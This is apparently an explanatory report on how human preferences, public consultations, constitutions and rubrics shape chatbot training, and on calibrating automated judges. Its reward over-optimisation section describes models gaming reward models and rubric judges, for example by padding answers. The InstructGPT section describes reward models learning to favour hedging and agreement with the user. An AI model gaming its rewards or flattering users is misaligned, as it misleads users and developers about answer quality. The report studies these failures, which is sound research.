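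*Community Alignment*, a newer dataset, has about 200,000 comparisons from more than 3,000 annotators in several languages. Several people judged the same prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on a single prompt. PRISM's participants mostly wrote their own prompts, which makes its conversations more natural but harder to compare directly.

Size alone doesn't make either dataset representative. Röttger and colleagues point out that estimating opinion on one item well may take dozens or hundreds of annotators. One project they cite collected toxicity labels from 641 people but could cover only 15 examples. With a fixed budget, a developer who wants better estimates for each item has to cover fewer items.

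### Asking the public to write the rules

Some developers have asked the public about the written rules their models follow. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran the best-known early attempt. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how they gathered principles through Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on each other's, and then trained a model on the resulting constitution.

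About 1,000 US adults submitted more than 1,100 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, kept statements with broad support and rewrote them as principles. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public version emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. The model trained on the public version showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing to answer.

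Coyne thinks this approach probably combines authority with evidence, because people outside the company choose the principles and a language model then applies them. The authority is limited because all the participants lived in the US, although people elsewhere use such models too, and because the researchers decided how to turn statements into principles. Requiring broad support also leaves the most divisive questions unanswered, and Coyne thinks authority is most appropriate for those.

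OpenAI has consulted the public about its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) then reports on a consultation with a similar number of people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the US. It worked as follows:

1. OpenAI wrote prompts on subjects where people might disagree about the best answer, and generated four answers to each.
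2. Each participant ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained the rankings.
3. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.
4. Researchers and a language model looked for places where the two rankings differed and proposed changes to the document.
5. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which proposals to adopt.

Participants agreed with the language model's rankings about 80% of the time. The largest differences concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure compares participants' choices with one model's interpretation of the Model Spec, which participants never read, so it doesn't directly measure support for the document. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation, so some of the agreement may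 come from the model rather than from the document.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the project, describes what happened to some of the proposals. One change clarified that the models may write political content for a broad audience on any topic, including a specific politician or party, provided the content doesn't manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics. Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed pending more work on safeguards.

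In Coyne's terms, the participants gave evidence and OpenAI kept the authority. There is a good reason for this, because someone who ranks four answers to one prompt can't see what would happen if millions of people used the same feature, while the reviewers could take that into account. But OpenAI also chose the prompts, said that changes to the most fundamental rules were less likely to be adopted, and didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views.

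The arrangement becomes a problem if a company presents the public's advice as shared control. Coyne calls this misattribution and warns that the public may then appear responsible while the company keeps most of the power. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as one way to "help keep humanity in control" of AI behaviour, which is a large claim for a consultation whose results the company can reject. To its credit, OpenAI lists the small sample, the requirement to read English and doubts about legitimacy among the project's limitations.

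### From rankings to reasons

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's follow-up to the 2025 project, used criteria to record the reasons behind participants' rankings. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (the answer should avoid this) to +10 (the answer should include this), and they could also write their own. After removing unusable material, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

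Hitzig and colleagues published the criteria in two forms. The full version keeps conflicting views, while the core version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that are compatible with each other. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version shows that some participants wanted no moral or religious comment, while others wanted the Islamic context or a discussion of power over women. The core version mentions gender equality but not Islam. It is easier to use, but they warn that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

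The full version has a less obvious bias, which favours ideas that the researchers thought of first. A criterion with average rating *r* from *n* people adds *r* × *n*^(1/4) to the score of an answer that satisfies it. If 16 people give a ready-made criterion an average rating of 6, it adds 12. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 6 adds only 6, because the researchers didn't show it to anyone else, though others might have liked it just as much.

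To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average order for about 75% of pairs. Disagreement between people would explain this gap. An average can be fairly predictable even if many individuals depart from it, so a developer that follows the average will still give many users an answer they like less.

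### Are preferences the right standard?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) question whether preferences should be the standard at all. They argue that a ranking of options leaves out much of what people's values mean to them. Some values may also have no common scale, so a daughter who cares about both honesty and comfort may have no settled preference between Answers A and B. Asking her to rank them may produce a choice she wouldn't make again tomorrow.

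Their other main argument is that theories of rational choice cover how to pursue preferences consistently, but not which preferences are acceptable. One CoVal prompt comes from a manager who wants to avoid hiring women without being sued. Participants gave a negative average rating to the criterion that the chatbot should comply as long as its advice was legal. If most of them had liked that criterion, answers that helped the manager would have scored higher. Hitzig and colleagues recognise the problem and say that a higher score isn't always better, but identifying when it isn't requires some standard other than the ratings.

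Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose holding each AI system to standards that suit its social role, such as general assistant, and having everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. A hospital would then ask what a good source of medical information should tell a frightened relative, rather than which answer relatives like best. This would explain why Answer C is unacceptable even if it comforts her most.

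The proposal still needs people's judgement, but it changes what they judge. Criteria with reasons, like those in CoVal, come closer to the standards it proposes than bare rankings do, though CoVal still weights them by popularity. People also have to negotiate the standards, and they won't always agree. Nurses might want the chatbot to ask before giving the figure, while some relatives insist on hearing it at once. The hospital would then need a rule for deciding, and both sides would need a reason to accept the result.

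## How do human judgements enter training?

Human judgements enter training as demonstrations, comparisons, written principles and rubrics. People can judge only a tiny share of the answers a chatbot will give, so every method needs a model to extend their judgements to new cases.

| Method | What people supply | What extends it to new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Sample answers | The language model, by imitating them |
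| Comparisons with a reward model | Choices between answers | A reward model that predicts such choices |
| Direct preference optimisation | Choices between answers | The language model itself |
| Constitution | A short list of principles | A model that applies the principles to answers |
| Rubrics | Criteria for a good answer to each request | A judge model that checks the criteria |

### Demonstrations

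OpenAI's InstructGPT project, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used demonstrations first and then comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. The contractors wrote sample answers to about 13,000 requests, most of which they had also written. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on these answers.

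Of the nineteen contractors who answered a survey about themselves, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three-quarters were under 35. The contractors' preferences shaped the model, as did those of the researchers, who changed the contractors' instructions during the project. While producing training data, contractors put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

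More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, yet the model could sometimes follow instructions in other languages. It often replied to these in English.

A demonstration gives no information about answers nobody wrote. If a nurse writes Answer B for the woman asking about her mother's cancer, training makes the words of Answer B more likely. The demonstration doesn't show whether opening with the survival figure, as Answer A does, would have been slightly worse or unacceptable.

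### Turning comparisons into a reward

Comparisons supply some of that missing information, and people often find it easier to choose between answers than to write one. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst for each of about 33,000 requests, so each ranking contains between 6 and 36 pairs of answers.

The reward model learns from these pairs to give each answer a number, *r*. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the numbers with people's choices:

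P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_B − *r*_A))).

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. Suppose ten annotators compare Answers A and B, and seven prefer B. A gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85, fits their votes best because the formula then gives 70%. If nine preferred B, the best-fitting gap would be about 2.2. During training, the program assigns each annotator's choice a penalty of −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the reward model gave that choice.

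The formula depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore don't establish which rewards belong to acceptable answers. If annotators compare Answer A with Answer C, which offers false comfort, the reward model can learn to score A higher even if the annotators would have rejected both.

The reward model also has to be trained on the individual votes to learn how divided people were. Coyne describes keeping only a single verdict as one option, but if that verdict is for B, the penalty keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores grows, so no finite gap fits best. InstructGPT usually had only one contractor's choice for each pair, so its reward model could learn about disagreement only from similar pairs on which contractors had chosen differently.

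Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. To test how well a reward model predicts the judgements of people it wasn't trained on, Ouyang and colleagues divided the contractors into five groups and repeatedly trained on four of them. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. This drop in accuracy is small, but it may be larger for people outside the pool, since all the contractors came from the same pool and worked under the same instructions.

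A reward model can also learn a pattern that nobody meant to teach. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues had told their contractors to reward humility. They suspect that the contractors often preferred answers that hedged, and that the reward model learned to favour hedging in general. A reward model can also learn to favour agreement if contractors prefer answers that agree with them.

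### Staying close to the starting point

The last stage of RLHF uses the reward model to train the language model. The language model generates an answer to a request, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model, which was trained this way, to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

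A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people compared. If training moves the language model far from its starting point, it may find strange answers that score highly by mistake. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance, and the program maximises

average reward − *β* × KL.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved. It is the average of log(*p*(*y*) / *p*_start(*y*)) over the answers *y* that the trained model gives, where *p*_start is the probability before this stage. The developer chooses *β*, and a smaller value allows stronger training. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show, the best possible result has a simple form:

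*p*(*y*) is proportional to *p*_start(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) / *β*).

Suppose the model starts by giving Answer A 80% of the time and Answer B 20%. B's reward is 0.85 higher than A's, based on the seven-to-three vote in B's favor. With *β* = 1, the weight of B is 0.2 × 7/3, or about 0.47, against 0.8 for A, so the trained model gives B about 37% of the time. With *β* = 0.25, the factor 7/3 is raised to the fourth power, and the model gives B about 88% of the time.

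| *β* | How often the model gives Answer B | How often it gives Answer A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 63% |
| 0.38 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The vote is the same in every row. It determines which answer becomes more common, but the strength of training determines how often the model still gives the minority's answer. Weak training leaves that answer as the usual one, while strong training almost eliminates it, even though three in ten annotators preferred it. The shares match the vote only when *β* is about 0.38, and that value would change if the model started from different probabilities. Real training also stops before it reaches the exact optimum.

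Choosing the *β* that reproduces the vote would satisfy fewer people than always giving the more popular answer, even though it might seem fairest. If 70% of relatives want Answer B and the model gives it to a random 70% of them, the chance that a relative gets the answer she wants is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. Always giving B would satisfy 70%. To do better than that, the model would have to work out from the conversation which answer each relative wants, and it can't learn to do this from a vote on A and B that lacks that information.

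### Direct preference optimisation

Training a reward model and then a language model is complicated and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by using the formula for the best result in reverse. If a trained model gives an answer more often than it did at the start, the formula implies how large a reward would have caused the change:

*r*(*y*) = *β* log(*p*(*y*) / *p*_start(*y*)) + a constant.

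The constant is the same for all answers to one request, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. Rafailov and colleagues put this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model directly on people's choices. The penalty for each pair is still −log *P*, but *P* now depends only on the language model's probabilities.

In the example with *β* = 1, training lowers the penalty until the implied reward for B exceeds that for A by 0.85. This happens when the model gives B about 37% of the time, exactly as with a reward model. The method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), therefore uses the same human choices and is designed to produce the same result. Rafailov and colleagues found that it did at least as well as the older method at controlling the sentiment of text, summarising and answering single requests, in experiments on models with up to 6 billion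 parameters.

DPO has no separate reward model to score new answers during training, so the language model itself has to generalize from people's choices to new requests. Unanimous votes are a problem for DPO too. If the data contain only one choice for a pair, and it is B, the penalty keeps falling as the probability of B over A approaches 100%, whatever the value of *β*. How often the model still gives A then depends heavily on what it learns from other pairs and on when the developer stops training.

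### Principles applied by a model

RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, too many for anyone to read and summarise. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a project at Anthropic, replaced the human labels about harm with roughly ten principles in plain language. Training started with an assistant that human feedback had made helpful but not harmless, and had two stages.

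1. **Criticise and revise.** The assistant answers a request that crowdworkers wrote to provoke a harmful reply. It then criticises its answer according to a principle and rewrites it. The program repeats this with principles drawn at random.
2. **Imitate the revisions.** A language model trains on the final versions, as it would on human demonstrations.
3. **Compare.** The resulting model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a model chooses the better one according to a principle.
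4. **Train on the comparisons.** These choices, together with human choices about helpfulness, train a reward model, which then trains the assistant.

Steps 1 and 2 make up the first stage, and steps 3 and 4 the second. For example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. The assistant then criticises its answer because the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and its revised answer advises against it.

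People still supply the principles, the harmful requests, some worked examples and all the helpfulness labels. They no longer judge whether a particular answer is harmful, because the model does this instead. How closely its judgements match people's is a separate question.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than an equally helpful one trained on human labels about harm. Part of this advantage may come from a change in how the crowdworkers judged answers. In Anthropic's previous work, they had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. This time, Bai and colleagues told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, and Constitutional AI was designed to produce harmless answers that weren't evasive.

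As with any written rule, someone has to decide how a principle applies to each answer. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares this with judges' work, which clarifies rules by applying them to varied cases. When past cases support several readings, judges have to choose between them by appealing to values such as justice. In Constitutional AI, a model makes these choices thousands of times, so developers have to read some of its verdicts as well as the principle to know what the principle means in practice.

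Bai and colleagues chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research purposes, and thought that a larger group of stakeholders should rework them. Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, as Caputo notes. OpenAI's Model Spec includes changes prompted by its public consultation. The norms in both documents therefore come from people, including some outside the company, but each company decides which outside norms to include.

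### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so developers don't need a model to predict what people would prefer. The program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests. The reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

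People still write the problems, solutions and tests, and bad code can earn a reward if the test is badly chosen. But people don't have to judge each answer, and two people who check the same sum should get the same result. The reward for an answer to the frightened woman is not based on a check of this kind.

A model can also reach a correct final answer through bad reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that adds criteria to penalise faulty steps in mathematical arguments that a check of the final answer would miss. It also reports that one project got better results by combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions than by using either alone.

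### Rubrics as rewards

Rubrics extend this kind of training to open questions by dividing "Is this a good answer?" into smaller questions that a judge model can answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each request its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, weighted 1.0 if essential, 0.7 if important and 0.3 if optional. "Pitfall" criteria, weighted 0.9, reward an answer for avoiding a likely mistake. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. A checkable reward is a special case in which the rubric has only one criterion.

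One of their examples is the question of how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. A formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has seven criteria with a total weight of 5.3. Suppose an answer applies the formula, uses the patient's data and explains the test result, but recommends all 780 units without a warning. It would meet criteria worth 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, or 2.0 of the 5.3, and receive a reward of 0.38 even though it could hurt the patient. The training program compares answers to the same request, so this answer would score lower than a safer one but higher than a vague one that met no criteria.

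Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall. To compare rubrics from different sources, they used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on about 3,500 of these conversations and tested them on another 1,000. All the rubric methods in the table use the single score.

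| Training method | Score on the test conversations |
|---|---|
| Imitate expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge scores the answer from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model alone | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model from reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics helped, and a model given a reference answer could write them about as well as physicians. When the model had no reference answer, its rubrics were barely better than showing the judge the reference answer directly. Much of the expert judgement therefore seems to have entered through the reference answers, with the rubrics making it easier for the judge to apply.

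However, HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, so the test favours models trained with rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both training and their main evaluation, so a model that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes could have benefited from the same mistakes in the test. Rubric training also gave better results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions where this objection is weaker, but the relative gain over training with a plain 1-to-10 score was at most 7%.

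### Too much of a good reward

Reward models and rubrics are proxies for what people want, and a proxy can fail when a model is optimised too heavily against it. Suppose annotators tend to prefer answers that begin with a sentence of sympathy. A reward model may learn to score sympathy highly without learning that too much is bad, so that further training produces three paragraphs of it before any information. The reward keeps rising while people like the answers less. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

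In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of optimising answers for a reward model. Repeatedly asking people to judge answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models on most of those pairs. They then optimised answers for a smaller model's reward and scored them with the gold model.

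The gold reward first rose and then fell. One way to optimise is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest reward. For this method, the gold reward followed

*R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*),

where *d* is the square root of KL, the distance from the starting model, and *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to the data. The gold reward peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues found the formula using up to 1,000 answers per request, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve.

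More data and larger reward models generally raised the peak, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The penalty for distance made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping early would, and did not raise the peak, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model, also have this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a formula of the same kind fits them, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

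How far a developer can safely train depends on how much people have told it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, argue that the greatest achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, KL),

where *M* is the number of comparisons. The reason is that *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and the training can only learn to favour the best of those. The best of many random draws improves very slowly as their number grows. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, so it raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. Once KL exceeds log *M*, moving further from the starting point brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation.

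Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model in place of people. Its choices could be made inconsistent, but they still reflected only one set of preferences, so neither study shows what happens when groups of people want different things.

Rubrics can fail during training because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these failures in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the judge's verdicts.

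With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues examined criteria for which the model had newly gained credit. Early in the model's medical training, all three panel members rejected 39% of these credits, and by the end they rejected 65%. A typical mistake was to give full credit to an answer that met only half of a criterion. If a rubric required the chatbot to ask what the woman wants to know and to offer the survival figure, the judge might accept an answer that only offered the figure. With the better judge, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of the new credits, and the share did not grow.

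The rubrics remained flawed even with the better judge. After medical training with that judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of requests when using the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of requests. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were about 1.1 points more complete than the original's, but 2.9 points less concise, 1.1 less relevant and 0.9 less factually correct.

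The content of the rubrics probably explains this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material, so a model could raise its score by adding more material. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the weights, and they trained each version only once. The panel was also made up of models, although they agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other. The training rubrics came from an automated process. The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench are less one-sided, with about 76% of the weight on containing something and 23% on avoiding something.

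Training on rubrics doesn't always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a smaller experiment with 402 requests and an average of about seven criteria each, which experts had curated. The average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while answers became a third shorter. The score probably overstates how well the method works, because the researchers used the same requests to choose the best version of the model, but the shorter answers show that training on rubrics need not lead to padding.

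An obvious remedy is to add criteria for what an answer should avoid, but they have to cover the mistakes that matter. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria that a model had written, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that predicting these mistakes often takes human intuition and expertise. For the cancer chatbot, a nurse who has watched such conversations go wrong could add "does not give a prognosis before finding out whether the patient wants one", and would need to keep adding criteria as training produced new kinds of bad answers.

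## How is an automated judge tied to human labels?

Developers tie a judge model to human labels by having people label a random sample of the answers it scores. They compare these labels with the judge's scores to measure its errors and correct its totals. The measured errors apply to one task and one set of instructions, so changing either requires new labels.

Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of its chatbot's replies to worried relatives nurses would accept. It has 10,200 replies, far too many for nurses to read. It could proceed as follows:

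1. The hospital defines what makes a reply acceptable, and puts the same question to the nurses and the judge.
2. Nurses label 200 replies drawn at random, without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. The judge labels the same 200, and the hospital measures how often the two agree.
4. The judge labels the other 10,000, and the hospital corrects the result for the errors it found in the sample.
5. The hospital repeats the exercise when the chatbot, the judge or the criterion changes.

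### Asking people and the judge the same question

Researchers often give the judge a different task from the human annotators without noticing. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) examines how studies of judge models used SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries. The original annotators compared five summaries at a time and rated fluency from 1 to 5, with fluency defined in terms of well-written, grammatical sentences. Later studies had judges rate summaries one at a time from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, or choose between two. One study gave the judge no definition of fluency, and another defined one star as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. If such a judge disagrees with the original labels, the difference in task may be the reason.

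Writing the criterion down once may not be enough. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira, 2024) describes "criteria drift", in which people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out what their criteria are. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen. For example, a nurse might start with the rule that a reply should ask before giving a prognosis. Reply 90 asks five questions in a row, and she realises that she objects to that too. Her first 89 labels then follow a different rule from the rest.

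The hospital can limit this problem by starting with a practice batch. The nurses label perhaps 50 replies, discuss them and revise the criterion. They then stop changing the criterion and label a fresh random sample. The practice replies shouldn't count towards the agreement figure, because the nurses used them to revise the criterion.

### Why people should judge first

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) warns against saving time by showing nurses the judge's verdicts and asking them to correct the mistakes, because people under time pressure tend to approve what the machine has proposed, even when it is wrong. The agreement figure would then partly measure the judge's influence on the nurses.

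Dietz also sees a problem with having people label without a model's help. Giving one score to a long answer is hard, and even experts get tired, miss details and contradict themselves. Dietz proposes that people choose the important pieces of information, called nuggets, and that a model then looks for them in the answers.

In Dietz's example, an expert reads reports on the avocado trade without seeing which systems wrote them. The expert highlights a sentence about criminal groups in Mexico and adds a note. A model turns the note into a question about how rising demand has contributed to crime, and the expert can edit it. The expert also marks each nugget as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid. Before settling on the wording, the expert can see which passages the model would count as a match, so some of the drift happens earlier, while the wording is still easy to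 change.

The model can't add nuggets of its own, so every criterion comes from a person. But it can still match criteria wrongly, as the judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments did when they gave full credit for half-met criteria. The hospital would therefore still need to compare the model's matches with people's. Dietz presents a prototype but doesn't report testing whether it produces better labels than the usual methods.

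### Earlier scores can sway the judge too

The judge also needs to work without seeing earlier verdicts. Software that makes a model revise its answers may leave the previous score in the text that the judge reads. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect with eight judge models and 20 fixed texts, including summaries, code reviews and creative writing. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 4 meant acceptance. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave the attempt number and a previous score. That score was a random number below 4, so it carried no information about the text.

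Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by an average of 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, which reduced their acceptance rates by 22 and 14 percentage points. Some of the other models' scores barely changed. For GPT-4.1 on one creative-writing task, a previous score of 1.0 had about the same effect as one of 3.9. The experiment can't show how much of the drop came from the previous score itself, because the attempt number appeared alongside it.

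Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 222 business messages that people said an older program had mislabelled. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the errors when the prompt left out the old label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it. A warning to ignore earlier verdicts protected GPT-4.1's accuracy on messages that the older program had labelled correctly, but did not help on the one scoring task where the researchers tried it. Leaving the earlier verdict out of the prompt is safer.

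Psychologists call this pull towards a number anchoring. In a classic experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then guessed what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Their estimates were 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

Some papers on judge models use "anchor" in an unrelated sense, for a baseline model with which the judge compares all the others. This kind of anchor contains no human judgement. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, studied 22 models on 750 requests. Comparing every pair would take 173,250 verdicts, while using a single baseline takes about 16,500. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, they tested how the choice of baseline affected agreement with a ranking based on human votes. About 66% of model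 pairs came out in the same order as in the human ranking when the strong model o3 was the baseline, compared with about 79% when Qwen3 32B was. On about 500 of the requests, o3 beat every other model, so those comparisons did little to separate the rest.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose the nurses and the judge label the hospital's 200 replies as follows:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
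|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses accept | 120 | 10 | 130 |
| Nurses reject | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

They agree on 160 replies, or 80%. Some of that agreement would occur even if the judge ignored the content of the replies. The nurses accept 65% and the judge accepts 75%, so by chance both would accept 0.65 × 0.75, or 48.75%, and both would reject 0.35 × 0.25, or 8.75%. Chance agreement is therefore 57.5%, so Cohen's kappa works out as follows:

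κ = (0.80 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575) ≈ 0.53.

Kappa is useful when one verdict is much more common than the other. If instead both accepted 155 replies, both rejected 5, and each accepted 20 that the other rejected, agreement would still be 80%, but kappa would be only about 0.09. Kappa would be this low because two judges who each accept 87.5% of replies at random would agree 78% of the time.

But kappa is a poor guide to the direction of the errors. In the original sample, the judge wrongly accepts 30 replies and wrongly rejects 10, so its acceptance rate is ten points too high. If it made 20 errors of each kind, kappa would be only slightly higher, at 0.56, but the acceptance rate would be correct. That judge would suit a hospital that wants only the overall rate, but not one deciding which replies to block, since one verdict in five would still be wrong.

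The hospital should also have two nurses label some of the same replies. If the nurses agree on only 82% of them, the judge's 80% agreement is close to a second nurse's, and the remaining disagreement may have little to do with errors by the judge.

### Correcting the judge's estimate

The judge now labels the other 10,000 replies and accepts 78%. In the sample its acceptance rate was ten points higher than the nurses', so the simplest correction is to subtract ten points, which gives 68%.

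The uncertainty comes mainly from the 200 labels. Each reply in the sample scores −1 if only the judge accepts it, 1 if only the nurses do, and 0 if they agree. The scores have an average of −0.10 and a variance of 0.19, so the standard error is √(0.19/200), or about 3.1 percentage points. With the small uncertainty from the 10,000 verdicts included, the 95% interval is 68% plus or minus 6.1 points.

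Without the judge, the hospital would have only the nurses' figure of 65%, plus or minus 6.6 points, and would need about 235 human labels to match the corrected estimate's precision. The judge's 10,000 verdicts add as much precision as about 35 more human labels. The judge's raw figure of 78% looks far more precise, at plus or minus 0.8 points, but that interval leaves out the judge's errors, which are much larger.

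Letting nurses see the judge's verdicts would also bias the correction. If the nurses adopted the judge's verdict in 20 of the 40 disagreements, half of each kind, agreement would rise to 90% and the apparent excess would fall to five points. The corrected estimate would then be 73%, even though neither the replies nor the nurses' real standards would have changed.

Subtracting the excess is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, a method for combining a few reliable labels with many predictions. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed how to calculate confidence intervals this way without assuming anything about how the predictions were made. The intervals are valid even if the predictions are biased, and better predictions make them narrower. The paper demonstrated the method on data from fields such as astronomy and ecology.

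A more flexible version, which *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out, gives the judge a weight λ:

estimate = λ × (judge's rate on the new replies) + (nurses' rate in the sample − λ × judge's rate in the sample).

With λ = 1 the estimate is the simple subtraction, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. It is unbiased for any fixed λ, and a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the human labels alone.

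The best weight here is about 0.6, because nurses accepted 80% of the replies that the judge accepted (120 of 150) and 20% of those it rejected (10 of 50), a difference of 60 points. The judge's acceptance rate was three points higher on the new replies than in the sample, so the nurses' rate should rise by about 1.8 points, from 65% to 67%. With this weight, the judge's verdicts narrow the interval to plus or minus 5.6 points, as much as about 82 extra labels would.

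An older method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, uses the judge's two error rates instead. The judge accepts 92.3% of the replies that nurses accept and 42.9% of those they reject. The share of good replies that would make such a judge accept 78% overall is

(0.78 − 0.429) / (0.923 − 0.429) ≈ 0.71.

| Method | Estimated acceptance rate | 95% interval (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 78% | ±0.8, ignoring the judge's errors |
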